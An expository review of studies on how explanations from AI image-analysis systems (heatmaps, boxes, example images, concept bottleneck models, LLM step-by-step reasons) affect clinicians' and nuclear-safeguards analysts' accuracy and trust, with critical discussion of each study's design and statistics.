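In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) chose examples to show radiologists how the system treats borderline images and what its mistakes look like. A typical case of pneumonia would only show them what they already know. Their work at Rutgers University was part of DARPA's explainable AI programme, and Turek describes it as a collaboration with GE Healthcare.

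The AI system, AlbuNet, looks for a collapsed lung. It estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a collapsed area, and a final step turns these estimates into a verdict. In the version that Folke and colleagues used, the final step has only four adjustable numbers, which determine how high the probabilities must be, and over how many pixels, before the system reports a collapsed lung.

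The method for choosing examples, Bayesian Teaching, treats an explanation as a lesson. For each new X-ray it works as follows:

1. The software draws four random images from the training data. One shows a collapsed lung that the system found, one a healthy lung that it recognised, one a false alarm and one a collapsed lung that it missed.
2. A simulated learner, which stands in for the human viewer, sets the four numbers from these images alone.
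3. The learner then judges the new X-ray. The more probable it finds the verdict that the real system gave, the better the four images are as a lesson.
4. After 10,000 such draws, the software picks at random from the sets that brought the learner within one in a million of certainty.

In symbols, if $D$ is a set of examples and $\Theta$ the system's verdict on the new X-ray,

$$P_T(D\mid\Theta) \propto P_L(\Theta\mid D)\,P_T(D)$$

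The left side is the probability that the teacher chooses $D$ to explain $\Theta$. On the right, $P_L(\Theta\mid D)$ is the learner's belief in the verdict after seeing the examples, and $P_T(D)$ is the teacher's prior preference among sets of examples, which here requires one image of each of the four types. The simulated learner has an easier task than a radiologist, because it starts with AlbuNet's pixel estimates and only has to learn the cut-offs. A radiologist also has to work out what AlbuNet responds to.

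Folke and colleagues tested the method with a medical student and seven radiology residents. For each of eight X-rays, participants gave their own diagnosis, then studied the four examples, each with the true diagnosis, the system's verdict and a heatmap. They then saw a heatmap of the X-ray itself, predicted the system's verdict and learned whether their prediction was correct. The system was right on only four of the eight X-rays, so someone who diagnosed every case correctly and expected the system to do the same would have predicted only four verdicts correctly. Participants predicted an average of six correctly, and everyone got at least five.

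When the radiologists made their own diagnoses on a scale from 0 (certainly no collapsed lung) to 100 (certainly a collapsed lung), their ratings averaged only 21 points higher when the condition was present. Turek concludes that they could predict the algorithm better than the condition. Folke and colleagues also report some progress on a separate question, whether people can tell when the system is right. Participants were more willing to certify the system for cases it had judged correctly than for those it had got wrong.

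It is unclear how much the examples contributed to the predictions. The heatmaps displayed the same pixel probabilities from which the system calculated its verdict, so a large bright patch strongly suggested a verdict of "collapsed lung". This makes the maps unusually faithful, but it also means participants could have predicted many verdicts from them alone. Nobody made the predictions without examples, and eight people are too few for firm conclusions.

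Examples have also had mixed effects in ultrasound. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, using a system that compares each image with typical ones. Seeing the system's estimate reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The added explanations affected the sonographers differently, and some did worse with them than without them.

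### What expertise changes

A marked region helps doctors find an abnormality and decide what it is, two tasks that depend on skill in different ways. Radiologists are trained to search the whole image, so they have often already seen what a box marks, while an emergency doctor is more likely to have missed it.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave advice on chest X-rays to about 220 radiologists and doctors in internal and emergency medicine. They varied whether the advice came with marks on the image and whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. The marks significantly improved the accuracy of the non-radiologists, who then did about as well as the radiologists. The marks had no significant effect on the radiologists, though they seemed to help on one difficult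 case. Only the non-radiologists rated advice more highly when it came with marks.

The advice in this experiment was always correct, so participants who accepted it without checking would always have been right. The results show that marks help non-radiologists use correct advice, but not that marks help them recognise incorrect advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* quotes the researchers' call for work on how to present advice to non-experts without encouraging "blind over-reliance". This study and the Prinster experiment took their X-rays from the same earlier set, so their findings that marks can help are not fully independent.

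Expertise mattered in the Prinster study too. When the advice was right, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with typical cases only if the tool reported high confidence, and radiologists only if it reported low confidence. Prinster and colleagues suggest that non-experts may find a box especially persuasive when reported confidence is high, and that experts may be especially sceptical of a typical case when it is low. But the researchers had also drawn tighter boxes and chosen clearer examples for the high-confidence advice, so the effect may come from the quality of the explanation instead of the reported confidence. The gap between ratings of right and wrong advice was larger for radiologists than for the other doctors, which is some evidence that radiologists were better at judging what they saw.

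### Annotated brain scans

A larger experiment included wrong advice and a condition without explanations. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports on a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers (other physicians and medical trainees) looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. An earlier abstract by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, almost certainly describes the same trial, since the numbers and design match.

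Each participant read all 50 scans three times in separate sessions: once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction and marks on the scan. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in skill between groups, though participants may have remembered some scans. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

The main finding was that rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice. Participants tended to reject correct advice when they were uncertain. Marks reduced this under-reliance and improved performance and confidence, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. The study's design may explain some of the imbalance, because the system made 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, giving participants four times as many opportunities to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice. With a less accurate system, accepting wrong advice could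 do more damage.

Yesil found that the odds of a correct diagnosis were 84% higher with correct, marked AI advice than with no AI (odds ratio 1.84, 95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). This comparison combines the effect of the prediction with the effect of the marks. Reading time fell by 1.8 seconds per scan, which could be due to chance.

Predictions can help less specialised readers considerably. In *Artificial intelligence assisted reader evaluation in acute CT* (2026), 30 readers judged head CT scans with and without an AI tool, and emergency clinicians with the tool found about as many critical abnormalities as radiologists without it. Readers overall also raised more false alarms with the tool, so part of the improvement came from being more willing to report an abnormality.

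### Heatmaps against a plain verdict

Radiographers, who take X-rays and in the UK sometimes also write the diagnostic report, have tested a simpler alternative to boxes and examples. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. Each participant viewed X-rays from up to three patients, chosen at random from 21. They first judged the images alone, then saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally received the system's yes/no verdict with its confidence as a percentage.

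The system had done well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of these 21 patients. The table shows how often participants were right at each stage.

| | Without AI | After the heatmap | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| System right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| System wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present, students | 63.3% | 50.7% | 59.9% |
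| Abnormality present, radiographers | 68.4% | 64.5% | 84.8% |

The heatmap did not improve overall accuracy and significantly reduced it when an abnormality was present. Seeing the system's verdict next improved accuracy, mostly when the verdict was right. The heatmap may have failed to help partly because participants saw it before the verdict, so they couldn't tell whether the bright area was evidence of a fracture or of healthy bone. The fixed order also makes the comparison uneven, because the improvement after the verdict may partly reflect another look at the same images. Viewing conditions were poor too, since 40 of the 94 participants used a mobile phone.

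Students said the heatmap changed their minds in 23.5% of responses and the system's verdict did in 32.7%. For radiographers, the figures were 14.3% and 19.3%. Both groups moved towards the system's answer. Between the first and last judgements, students' accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points when the system was right and fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong. Radiographers' accuracy rose by 14.7 points and fell by 4.3, so they gained as much as students from correct advice and lost less accuracy from wrong advice. These accuracy figures are net changes, so they don't show any switches that cancelled each other out.

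Participants had done better without AI on the patients the system misjudged than on those it judged correctly, so they could have corrected many of its errors by keeping their first opinion. But they could not have relied on the system's confidence percentage to decide when to do so. It was 99.3% when the system missed an abnormality in one patient, but only 83.6% when it correctly identified one in another. Participants' average trust did fall, by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

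More experienced people rarely said that AI would change their minds. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024), 12 radiographers with postgraduate training in diagnosis each examined 18 patients' X-rays. They said the AI would change their minds in only two of 216 responses, and that it might in 35. On images they considered abnormal, they completely disagreed with the location marked by the heatmap in 45.8% of cases and completely agreed in 22.2%. Yet their majority diagnosis matched the system's for 26 of the 30 patients in the study.

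The more closely the heatmap matched a radiographer's own findings, the more the radiographer trusted the system (a correlation of 0.58). Trust was less strongly correlated with agreement with the verdict (0.37). But trust was unrelated to willingness to change a diagnosis, so a misplaced heatmap lowered participants' opinion of the system without affecting what they would do. The study had no independent diagnoses and took the participants' majority view as the truth, so it is unknown whether they were right to keep their diagnoses.

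### The explanation closest to clinical reasoning

Staging a cancer, or deciding how far it has spread, takes more steps than finding a fracture. Radiologists consider the size and position of the tumour and any spread to lymph nodes or other organs. PET-CT scans help because they show areas of unusual sugar uptake, common in tumours, on top of the patient's anatomy. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, published on 13 July 2026, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues worked with ten radiologists who stage lung cancer.

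Each radiologist staged three patients. For each patient, they saw a recommendation and then a different type of explanation: a heatmap, a plot that placed the patient among others by features the system had supposedly learned, or a decision tree that set out the staging rules step by step. A consultant had prepared the recommendations and explanations from real reports, with one recommendation altered for each participant to create a disagreement.

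In interviews, participants trusted the decision tree most because it followed radiologists' own reasoning. It also took the most effort to read, and some found it excessive for simple cases. Six participants ranked the heatmap first, and two ranked the tree first. The heatmap was quick and fitted their usual way of looking for tumours, but it showed only that the system had found a tumour, not why it had assigned a particular stage. Participants wanted the option of more detail for harder cases.

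Radiologists said they were more likely to adopt the system with any of the three explanations than without one. The study also reports that all three were significantly useful, but it tested only whether ratings exceeded 1, the lowest possible rating on a scale from 1 to 5, which is a very easy test to pass. The ten participants are co-authors of the paper, and one of the listed affiliations is Mirada Medical, the company whose software they used.

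Participants changed a patient's stage only once after seeing an explanation, and never after seeing the decision tree. Each radiologist saw only one patient with each explanation, so the study can't show whether the tree would improve staging in regular use.

The plot was the least popular explanation, partly because its format was unfamiliar. But it also revealed a flaw in the simulated system's reasoning, which relied too heavily on a lesion's distance from the main tumour. Baskerville and colleagues report that participants often blamed such flaws on the explanation instead of the system. A developer who chose explanations by popularity might therefore discard one because it had exposed a fault.

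## Skin cancer and written reasons: explanations in the doctor's own terms

The decision tree for lung cancer followed the doctor's own reasoning. Dermatologists have tested on a larger scale whether explanations of this kind help. They diagnose melanoma, the skin cancer that causes the most deaths, partly by looking for known features in a magnified photograph of the lesion. An AI system can list those features as the reasons for its diagnosis.

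### Naming the feature as well as the place

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system to close the interpretability gap that heatmaps leave. It distinguishes melanomas from nevi, or ordinary moles, lists the features that support each diagnosis, and marks where each feature appears. They trained it on images in which dermatologists had annotated the diagnostic features.

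Few earlier systems had explained their decisions in dermatologists' own terms. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Seventeen used explanations based on images, and only eight used written explanations in concepts familiar to dermatologists.

In the study's three phases, dermatologists diagnosed lesions on their own, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. According to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, 116 clinicians took part. Compared with the AI's diagnosis alone, adding the explanations significantly raised dermatologists' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system. The researchers also measured accuracy, but their summary of the results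 does not report a significant gain. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a doubtful benefit, since a doctor who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis has less reason to check it.

Chanda and colleagues also report that the system's explanations closely matched those of dermatologists, as one would expect because it learned from dermatologists' annotations. The match makes the explanations plausible, but not necessarily faithful to how the system reached its decisions.

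A year later, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) provided better evidence on accuracy. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images after seeing an AI's diagnosis of each, then diagnosed the same images with explanations added, while eye trackers recorded where they looked. With the explanations, their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain (P = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

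The gain is about half an image per dermatologist. Part of it may come from looking at the same lesions a second time, since everyone saw the explanations second. By a rough calculation that counts only how many people improved and how many got worse, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in 13. The explanations may well help, but an experiment in which half the dermatologists saw them first would be more convincing.

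The dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the system and when the lesion was complex. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as a sign of greater mental effort. Disagreement may have caused the doctors to look harder or resulted from it.

### A verdict built from named features

The 2024 system belongs to a family called concept bottleneck models. An ordinary classifier goes from the image's internal features straight to a label. A concept bottleneck model first gives each named concept a score for how strongly it appears in the image, and then calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone. In the simplest version, the second step is a weighted sum:

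$$s = b + \sum_k w_k\,c_k$$

Here $c_k$ is the score for concept $k$, $w_k$ is the weight the model learned for it, and $b$ is a constant. In an invented example of one lesion, $b$ is zero and a total above zero means melanoma. A score of zero means no evidence either way. A regular pigment network, an even mesh of brown lines, counts against melanoma.

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
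|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 1.5 | 1.0 | +1.5 |
| Several colours | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Regular pigment network | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Total | | | +0.8 |

The model classifies the lesion as melanoma, mainly because of its border. A dermatologist who examines the lesion and finds the border smooth can set the border score to zero. The total then falls to −0.7, and the classification changes to nevus.

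*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which its model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" in a lesion and diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer. When the researchers set that one concept to zero, the model gave the correct diagnosis. A heatmap provides no way to correct a single reason like this. A doctor can also use the model to answer DARPA's second question, "Why not something else?", because it has a separate set of weights for each diagnosis. The doctor can therefore compare what each concept added to the two leading candidates.

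The second step is faithful by design, because the contributions add up to the verdict, but the first is still opaque. As De Santis and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can tell from the model how it scored a concept, and it may have learned the concept from a shortcut.

### How information leaks past the names

A concept score can include information other than the concept it is named after, a problem researchers call information leakage. Suppose doctors tend to photograph suspicious lesions next to a ruler. During training, the model could learn to add 0.3 to the "irregular border" score whenever a ruler is in the picture. The final step would count the extra 0.3 as evidence of melanoma, and the display would still give "irregular border" as the reason.

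One way to detect leakage is to replace the concepts with random words. If the model relies on the concepts' meanings, its accuracy should collapse. De Santis and colleagues tried this on photographs of 200 bird species, which an ordinary classifier identified correctly 76.7% of the time. One existing type of concept model was almost as accurate with random words, even when it used only one or two of them per prediction. Its developers had assigned each concept to particular species and annotated it only in pictures of those species, so learning a concept was nearly the same as learning the species, whatever word was attached to it.

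When the researchers annotated each concept across all the images instead, accuracy fell for both random words and real concepts. Real concepts then had a slight advantage as long as the model could use only a few at a time.

The number of concepts must be limited because too many can leave the model as opaque as before. A network represents an image internally as a fixed quantity of numbers, and each concept score is a mixture of them. With enough different mixtures, the final step can recover the original numbers, just as two numbers can be worked out from their sum and difference. The concept scores then encode all the information in the network's internal representation. Earlier work that De Santis and colleagues cite found that even an untrained concept layer could match an ordinary classifier in this way.

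For the eye-tracking study, Chanda and colleagues modified the 2024 version of the system, which had learned only from annotated images and did not generalise well. They added an output layer that also learned from images without annotations. A model can learn from such images which lesions are melanomas, but not which features make them so. The change brought the system's balanced accuracy on images from outside the original collection to 76.9%, about the same as an ordinary classifier's 77.1%. But the more a diagnosis depends on training with unannotated images, the less certain it is that the listed features account for it.

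### Concepts taken from the network itself

Developers have often asked a language model to propose the concepts. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that such lists included "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show, and "medical report", which was not in the images. They took the concepts from a trained classifier instead:

1. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, separates the classifier's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active for any one image.
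2. A language model that can read images, GPT-4.1, compares ten pictures that activate a feature with ten that do not, and proposes a name.
3. The same model marks whether the named concept is present in up to 1,000 images.
4. A concept bottleneck model learns to detect the concepts from these annotations and to classify images from their scores.

The researchers require that, on average, five concepts cover at least 95% of the total contributions to a decision. A particular image may therefore need more than five, and other concepts can still have a small influence. MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, from March 2026, gives a somewhat stricter limit of only five concepts per prediction, intended to keep unwanted information out.

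On a public collection of skin lesions with seven diagnoses, the new model reached a balanced accuracy of 70.1% under this limit, compared with 64.6% for the best earlier concept model and 75.4% for the ordinary classifier. Providing the explanation therefore lowers balanced accuracy by about five percentage points. A hospital would have to decide whether doctors with an explanation catch enough extra errors to make up for that loss, but the researchers did not test the model with doctors.

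Leakage remains, since models given random words instead of real concepts still did far better than guessing. Once the bird model could use ten or more concepts, real concepts worked hardly better than random words. "The model might secretly use concepts we are unaware of," De Santis told MIT News.

Concepts taken from the network are also less certain to match the doctor's own. The classifier does use these features, but a language model chose their names, and De Santis and colleagues treat each name as a hypothesis. Some concepts that their model linked to ordinary moles referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 misread the highlighting around the mole. In Chanda's first system, by contrast, dermatologists supplied the vocabulary, but a classifier trained without being restricted to those terms might have relied on something else.

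Two other projects address parts of the problem. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty for leakage during training and tests the result on birds and on topics such as sport and food. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, explain an existing classifier by mapping where each concept appears. They measure a concept's influence by blanking out its region and recording the fall in the verdict's probability as a share of the original. A drop from 0.8 to 0.6 gives an influence of 0.25. As with covered X-rays, the blanked patch may itself disturb the classifier. Their images show everyday objects, birds and dogs, so the method's value for medicine is unproven.

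### Step-by-step reasons from a language model

A language model can write its reasons in full sentences without a list of concepts. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasons help in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and to type the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

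The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group had no help. The other three saw advice written by GPT-4, which was already an old model when the experiment ran in late 2025. Each of these groups saw a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the model's mistakes in the advice.

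The table compares the three formats. Some figures for how often radiologists followed the advice are ranges because the rate depended on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. For the ranked list, "advice" means the first diagnosis. The group without help had 24 members.

| | Diagnosis only | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
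| Model's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no help, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Right advice followed | 81.2–90.1% | 75.0–87.7% | 90.8–94.0% |
| Wrong advice followed | 25.0–30.6% | 63.3–80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step reasons produced a significant gain over no help (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). They also beat the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points, though the lower bound was only 0.3 (interval 0.3 to 14.2). The radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, so asking them would not have identified the best one. In every group, the radiologists did worse than the model alone.

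Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with a plain diagnosis (25.0% to 30.6%).

The advantage over the plain diagnosis must therefore have other sources. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it was right about one more patient, and radiologists followed its correct advice more often. The researchers still found an advantage for step-by-step reasons after adjusting for whether the advice was correct. But the advantage was no longer statistically significant when they included only the patients for whom every format was equally right or equally wrong, probably eight judging by the percentages. For those patients, radiologists' accuracy was 89.6% with the plain diagnosis,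 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning. This comparison is limited too, because it leaves out the patients for whom the formats gave different advice.

The ranked list worked poorly when its first diagnosis was wrong, which happened with seven patients. For three of them, the correct diagnosis was second on the list, yet radiologists usually gave the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of others. That may explain errors when the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, but not when it was second. The rates for wrong advice are also based on only four to seven patients per format, and not always the same ones, so some of the differences between formats may come from the patients.

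### What a doctor can check in a written reason

A written reason contains two claims: that the image shows a certain feature, and that this feature led to the verdict. A doctor can often check the first by looking at the image. If the reason is an irregular border at the lower left of a mole, the dermatologist can examine the border there, and marking the region makes this quicker. The doctor can't do this if the reason is vague or refers to something the image can't show.

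A dermatologist can't check the second claim, because confirming that the border is irregular doesn't show whether the system used it. A concept bottleneck model at least calculates its verdict from the concepts' scores. A language model's sentences have no such link to the verdict, and Spitzer and colleagues themselves cite research that found these explanations unfaithful to the model's decision.

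The radiologists gave little sign of checking even the first claim. When the step-by-step advice reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, they followed it in 94.0% of cases, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was correct. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the images and ignored the text, which would have been sensible but would mean that the reasoning did not persuade them.

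Fluent explanations are harder to check, because a language model can write reasons that fit whatever diagnosis it has reached. Whenever a step-by-step diagnosis was wrong, its explanation was wrong too. To catch the error, the radiologist had to find the false statement about the patient or the scan in almost 190 words of coherent prose. Linking each statement to a place on the image would make that search easier, but the experiment did not include such a display.

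### Telling lay users about the model's limits

Another approach is to tell people what a system gets wrong before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a preregistered online study with 418 people in the UK who were not doctors. Each participant saw 15 skin lesions with a melanoma score, a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the training data, and a heatmap. For each lesion, they rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy.

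Each participant had received one of five introductions. One group saw no example predictions, one saw confident examples, one saw unconfident examples, and one saw a confident and an unconfident example. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that a slight rotation, blur or change of brightness could greatly alter the system's output for the same lesion.

People who had learned about this weakness trusted the predictions more than people who had seen no examples, with average ratings of 73 and 67 out of 100. But the warned group had also seen examples, so the warning may not explain the difference. Their trust did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the same kinds of example without the warning. The study therefore gives little evidence that the warning itself affected trust.

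Whether higher trust is a mistake depends on how often the system is right. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six measures of the system's performance. The fifth group and the group without examples differed on only three of these measures in how well their trust matched performance. Trust did not become better matched over the 15 cases either, which is unsurprising because the participants never learned the true diagnoses and could not know which predictions were wrong. They also gave nearly identical answers to questions about trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93.

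These results are relevant to skin-cancer apps for the public, but they can't replace results from doctors. The participants had only a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, so they had little basis for disagreeing with a score. A dermatologist forms an independent diagnosis and often learns from a later biopsy whether it was right. A dermatologist who knows that a slight blur can change the output could also take a second photograph and check whether the output stays the same. The participants also didn't have to decide anything about the lesions, so the study measured trust but not reliance. An experiment with dermatologists would need to measure whether knowing the system's limits helped them rely on it more appropriately.

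## Satellite images for nuclear inspectors: errors the system does not mark

A dermatologist can check a system's written reason by looking at the mole, but when a system finds nothing in an image, it usually shows no explanation, so the supervisor has no particular spot or claim to check. This matters a great deal in nuclear safeguards, the measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states use their civilian nuclear programmes peacefully. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, has run a series of experiments on how people handle image software's errors in this field.

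### What safeguards analysts look for

States declare their nuclear material and facilities, and the IAEA checks the declarations. *When Does Seeing Become Believing?* (Matzen, 2022) lists three things the agency tries to detect: the diversion of nuclear material, the misuse of known facilities and the development of unknown ones. The agency's evidence includes satellite images, surveillance camera footage and open-source photographs, as well as measurements and samples taken on site.

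According to Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, in *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools*, data is growing too fast for analysts and inspectors to review everything relevant without algorithms. Developers are therefore building models that search images for objects of interest, such as a power station's cooling towers. A typical model draws a box around each object it detects. The box is a very limited explanation because it shows where the object may be but not why the model marked it.

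### A T among Ls

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) replaced satellite images with a standard laboratory puzzle. Each image showed ten shapes on a cloudy grey background. The target was a T with a centred crossbar, and the other shapes looked like Ls because their crossbars were off-centre. People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk marked each of 120 images "target present" or "target absent", and 72 of the images contained a T.

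In the first experiment, 37 people working without help answered correctly for 80% of the images and found about 74% of the Ts. In the second, 208 people saw blue boxes that supposedly came from a machine learning algorithm. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves so that the output was right on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of the images, depending on the group. Participants knew the boxes could be wrong, but not how often, and received no feedback.

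The errors were split equally among three kinds. In a false alarm, the image had no T, but a box marked an L. In a miss, the image had a T but no box. In the third kind, the image had a T, but the box marked an L instead.

| Accuracy of the boxes | Errors of each kind | Score from following every box | Participants' score | False alarms rejected | Missed targets found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 67% | 87% | near 100% | under 70% |
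| 60% | 16 | 73% | 88% | near 100% | under 70% |
| 70% | 12 | 80% | 91% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 8 | 87% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 4 | 93% | 96% | 89% | 52% |
| 95% | 2 | 97% | 97% | lower than at 50% | under 70% |

Matzen and colleagues give exact false alarm and miss rates at only three levels and show the others in charts. The third column, calculated from the number of errors, gives the score of someone who answers "target present" whenever there is a box and "target absent" otherwise. This score is higher than the accuracy of the boxes because a box on the wrong shape still leads to the right answer if there is a T elsewhere in the image.

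More accurate boxes raised participants' overall scores and made them faster. Even boxes that were wrong half the time helped, because they made many hard-to-see Ts easy to find. But participants improved less on the boxes as the boxes became more accurate. They scored 20 percentage points higher than someone who followed every box when the boxes were least accurate, but about the same when the boxes were most accurate.

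Participants also overlooked more of the remaining errors when the boxes were more accurate. They rejected significantly fewer false alarms when the boxes were 95% accurate than when they were 50% accurate, although they only had to look at the letter inside the box. They found about two thirds of the targets the system had missed at 70% and 80% accuracy, and about half at 90%.

### How firm the decline is

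The evidence that people handle misses badly is much stronger than the evidence that they get worse at it as the system improves. Each participant in the 90% group saw only four misses. By a rough calculation, the drop from 67% to 52% is about two standard errors, which is borderline, and Matzen and colleagues describe the effect of accuracy on misses as little or none. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, an earlier presentation by the same team (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2022), states more firmly in a heading that users' ability to overcome errors decreases as the model improves.

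Three further experiments, with 1,190 people in the analysis, gave mixed results. When all the system's errors were misses, participants found 48% of the missed targets at 70% accuracy, 43% at 80% and 37% at 90%, but this trend was not significant. The trend was significant when two thirds of the errors were misses and the rest were false alarms. In the last two experiments, which varied the instructions, the system's accuracy had no significant effect on misses.

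In these later experiments, people found between 19% and 51% of the Ts that the system had failed to box, depending on the group. The 37 people who searched without help had found 74% of the Ts. Both sets of participants came from the general pool of online workers, whereas the second experiment had used workers with a record of high-quality work. The boxes may therefore have made people much worse at finding a T without a box, although this comparison exaggerates the harm. Matzen and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 60%, which removed careless people from the unaided group, but someone equally careless could pass in the later experiments by following the boxes. The researchers excluded 36% of participants from the unaided experiment and about 13% from each of the later ones.

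### Why a miss is harder to catch than a false alarm

A false alarm gives the supervisor a single place to check. Participants only had to decide whether the boxed letter was a T. When an image had no box, they had to search all ten letters, as the unaided group did.

Response times suggest that people fail differently on false alarms and misses. Participants who wrongly accepted a false alarm answered faster than those who rejected it, so they probably didn't check the letter properly. On misses, wrong answers took about as long as right ones, so many participants apparently searched for an unmarked T and failed to find it. Telling people to be more careful may help with false alarms, but with misses they also need to be able to see the target.

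A more accurate system also makes it less rewarding to search the images without boxes. At every level of accuracy in the second experiment, 48 of the 120 images had no box. When the boxes were 50% accurate, 20 of those 48 images contained a T. At 90% accuracy only four did, and at 95% only two. Participants who searched less as the boxes improved may have been responding sensibly to how rarely there was a T to find, but searching less is dangerous when missing a single object matters a great deal.

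Heatmaps would help with only some missed objects. If the network responded to a cooling tower too weakly for the system to draw a box around it, a warm patch might still lead the analyst to it. But if the network did not respond to the tower at all, a faithful heatmap would leave that spot cold and direct the analyst's attention elsewhere. The analyst would also need to know what the system could have missed, for example because cloud covered part of the site or the image was too coarse to show a tower. Showing this would follow NIST's principle that a system should recognise the limits of its knowledge, but the Sandia experiments did not test such a display.

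### How many misses get through

Suppose an archive contains 1,000 images with a target, and the software leaves 30%, 20% or 10% of the targets unmarked. The share of unmarked targets that people find comes from the experiments at 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy. Suppose also that people accept every correct box, which is close to what participants did, and that no box is in the wrong place.

| Targets left unmarked | Not found at the rates of experienced online workers | Not found at the rates of general online workers |
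|---|---|---|
| 300 | 102 | 156 |
| 200 | 66 | 114 |
| 100 | 48 | 63 |

The middle column uses data from the second experiment, and the last column uses data from the groups for whom every error was a miss. Without software, people who find 74% of targets would overlook 260 of 1,000, so even the worst system in the table helps.

When the system leaves 100 targets unmarked instead of 200, the number that experienced workers also miss falls from 66 to 48. It would have fallen to 33 if they had still found 67% of the unmarked targets. Their lower detection rate cancels almost half of the improvement. The better system would lead to more missed targets overall only if that rate fell below 34%.

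Searching the unmarked images finds far less when targets are rare. Suppose that only ten of 10,000 satellite images show an undeclared facility, and that the software is right on 90% of the images with a facility and 90% of those without. It draws boxes on 1,008 images, nine of which show a facility. The tenth facility is in one of the 8,992 images without a box. The unaided participants took an average of five seconds per image. At that speed, an analyst would need about twelve and a half hours to search all the unmarked images, and at the 52% rate would have only about an even chance of finding the facility. A real satellite image takes much longer to search than ten letters, so the actual search would take longer.

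### Instructions and extra boxes

In one experiment, Matzen and colleagues tried to make people more alert by telling some participants that correctly identifying the images without a target was the most important part of the task. These participants found 51%, 36% and 38% of the targets the system missed at the three levels of accuracy, compared with 28%, 20% and 30% among people asked only to classify every image correctly. The instruction seems to have worked because it made people spend more time on images without boxes.

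A direct warning was less effective. Participants told to look out for targets the software had missed found only 30% to 32% of them. Those given a general warning about model errors found slightly more, 35% to 41%. Agencies might therefore get better results by asking analysts to confirm that an unmarked image is empty than by reminding them that the software can miss things. Even with the best instruction, participants failed to find about half of the targets the software had missed.

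Matzen and colleagues also suggest marking possible targets even when the model's confidence is fairly low. This would turn some misses into hits but add false alarms, which people are better at correcting. False alarms might also keep supervisors alert. With boxes that were 90% accurate, participants found 26% of the unmarked targets when a third of the errors were false alarms and 44% when two thirds were, though this difference could be due to chance.

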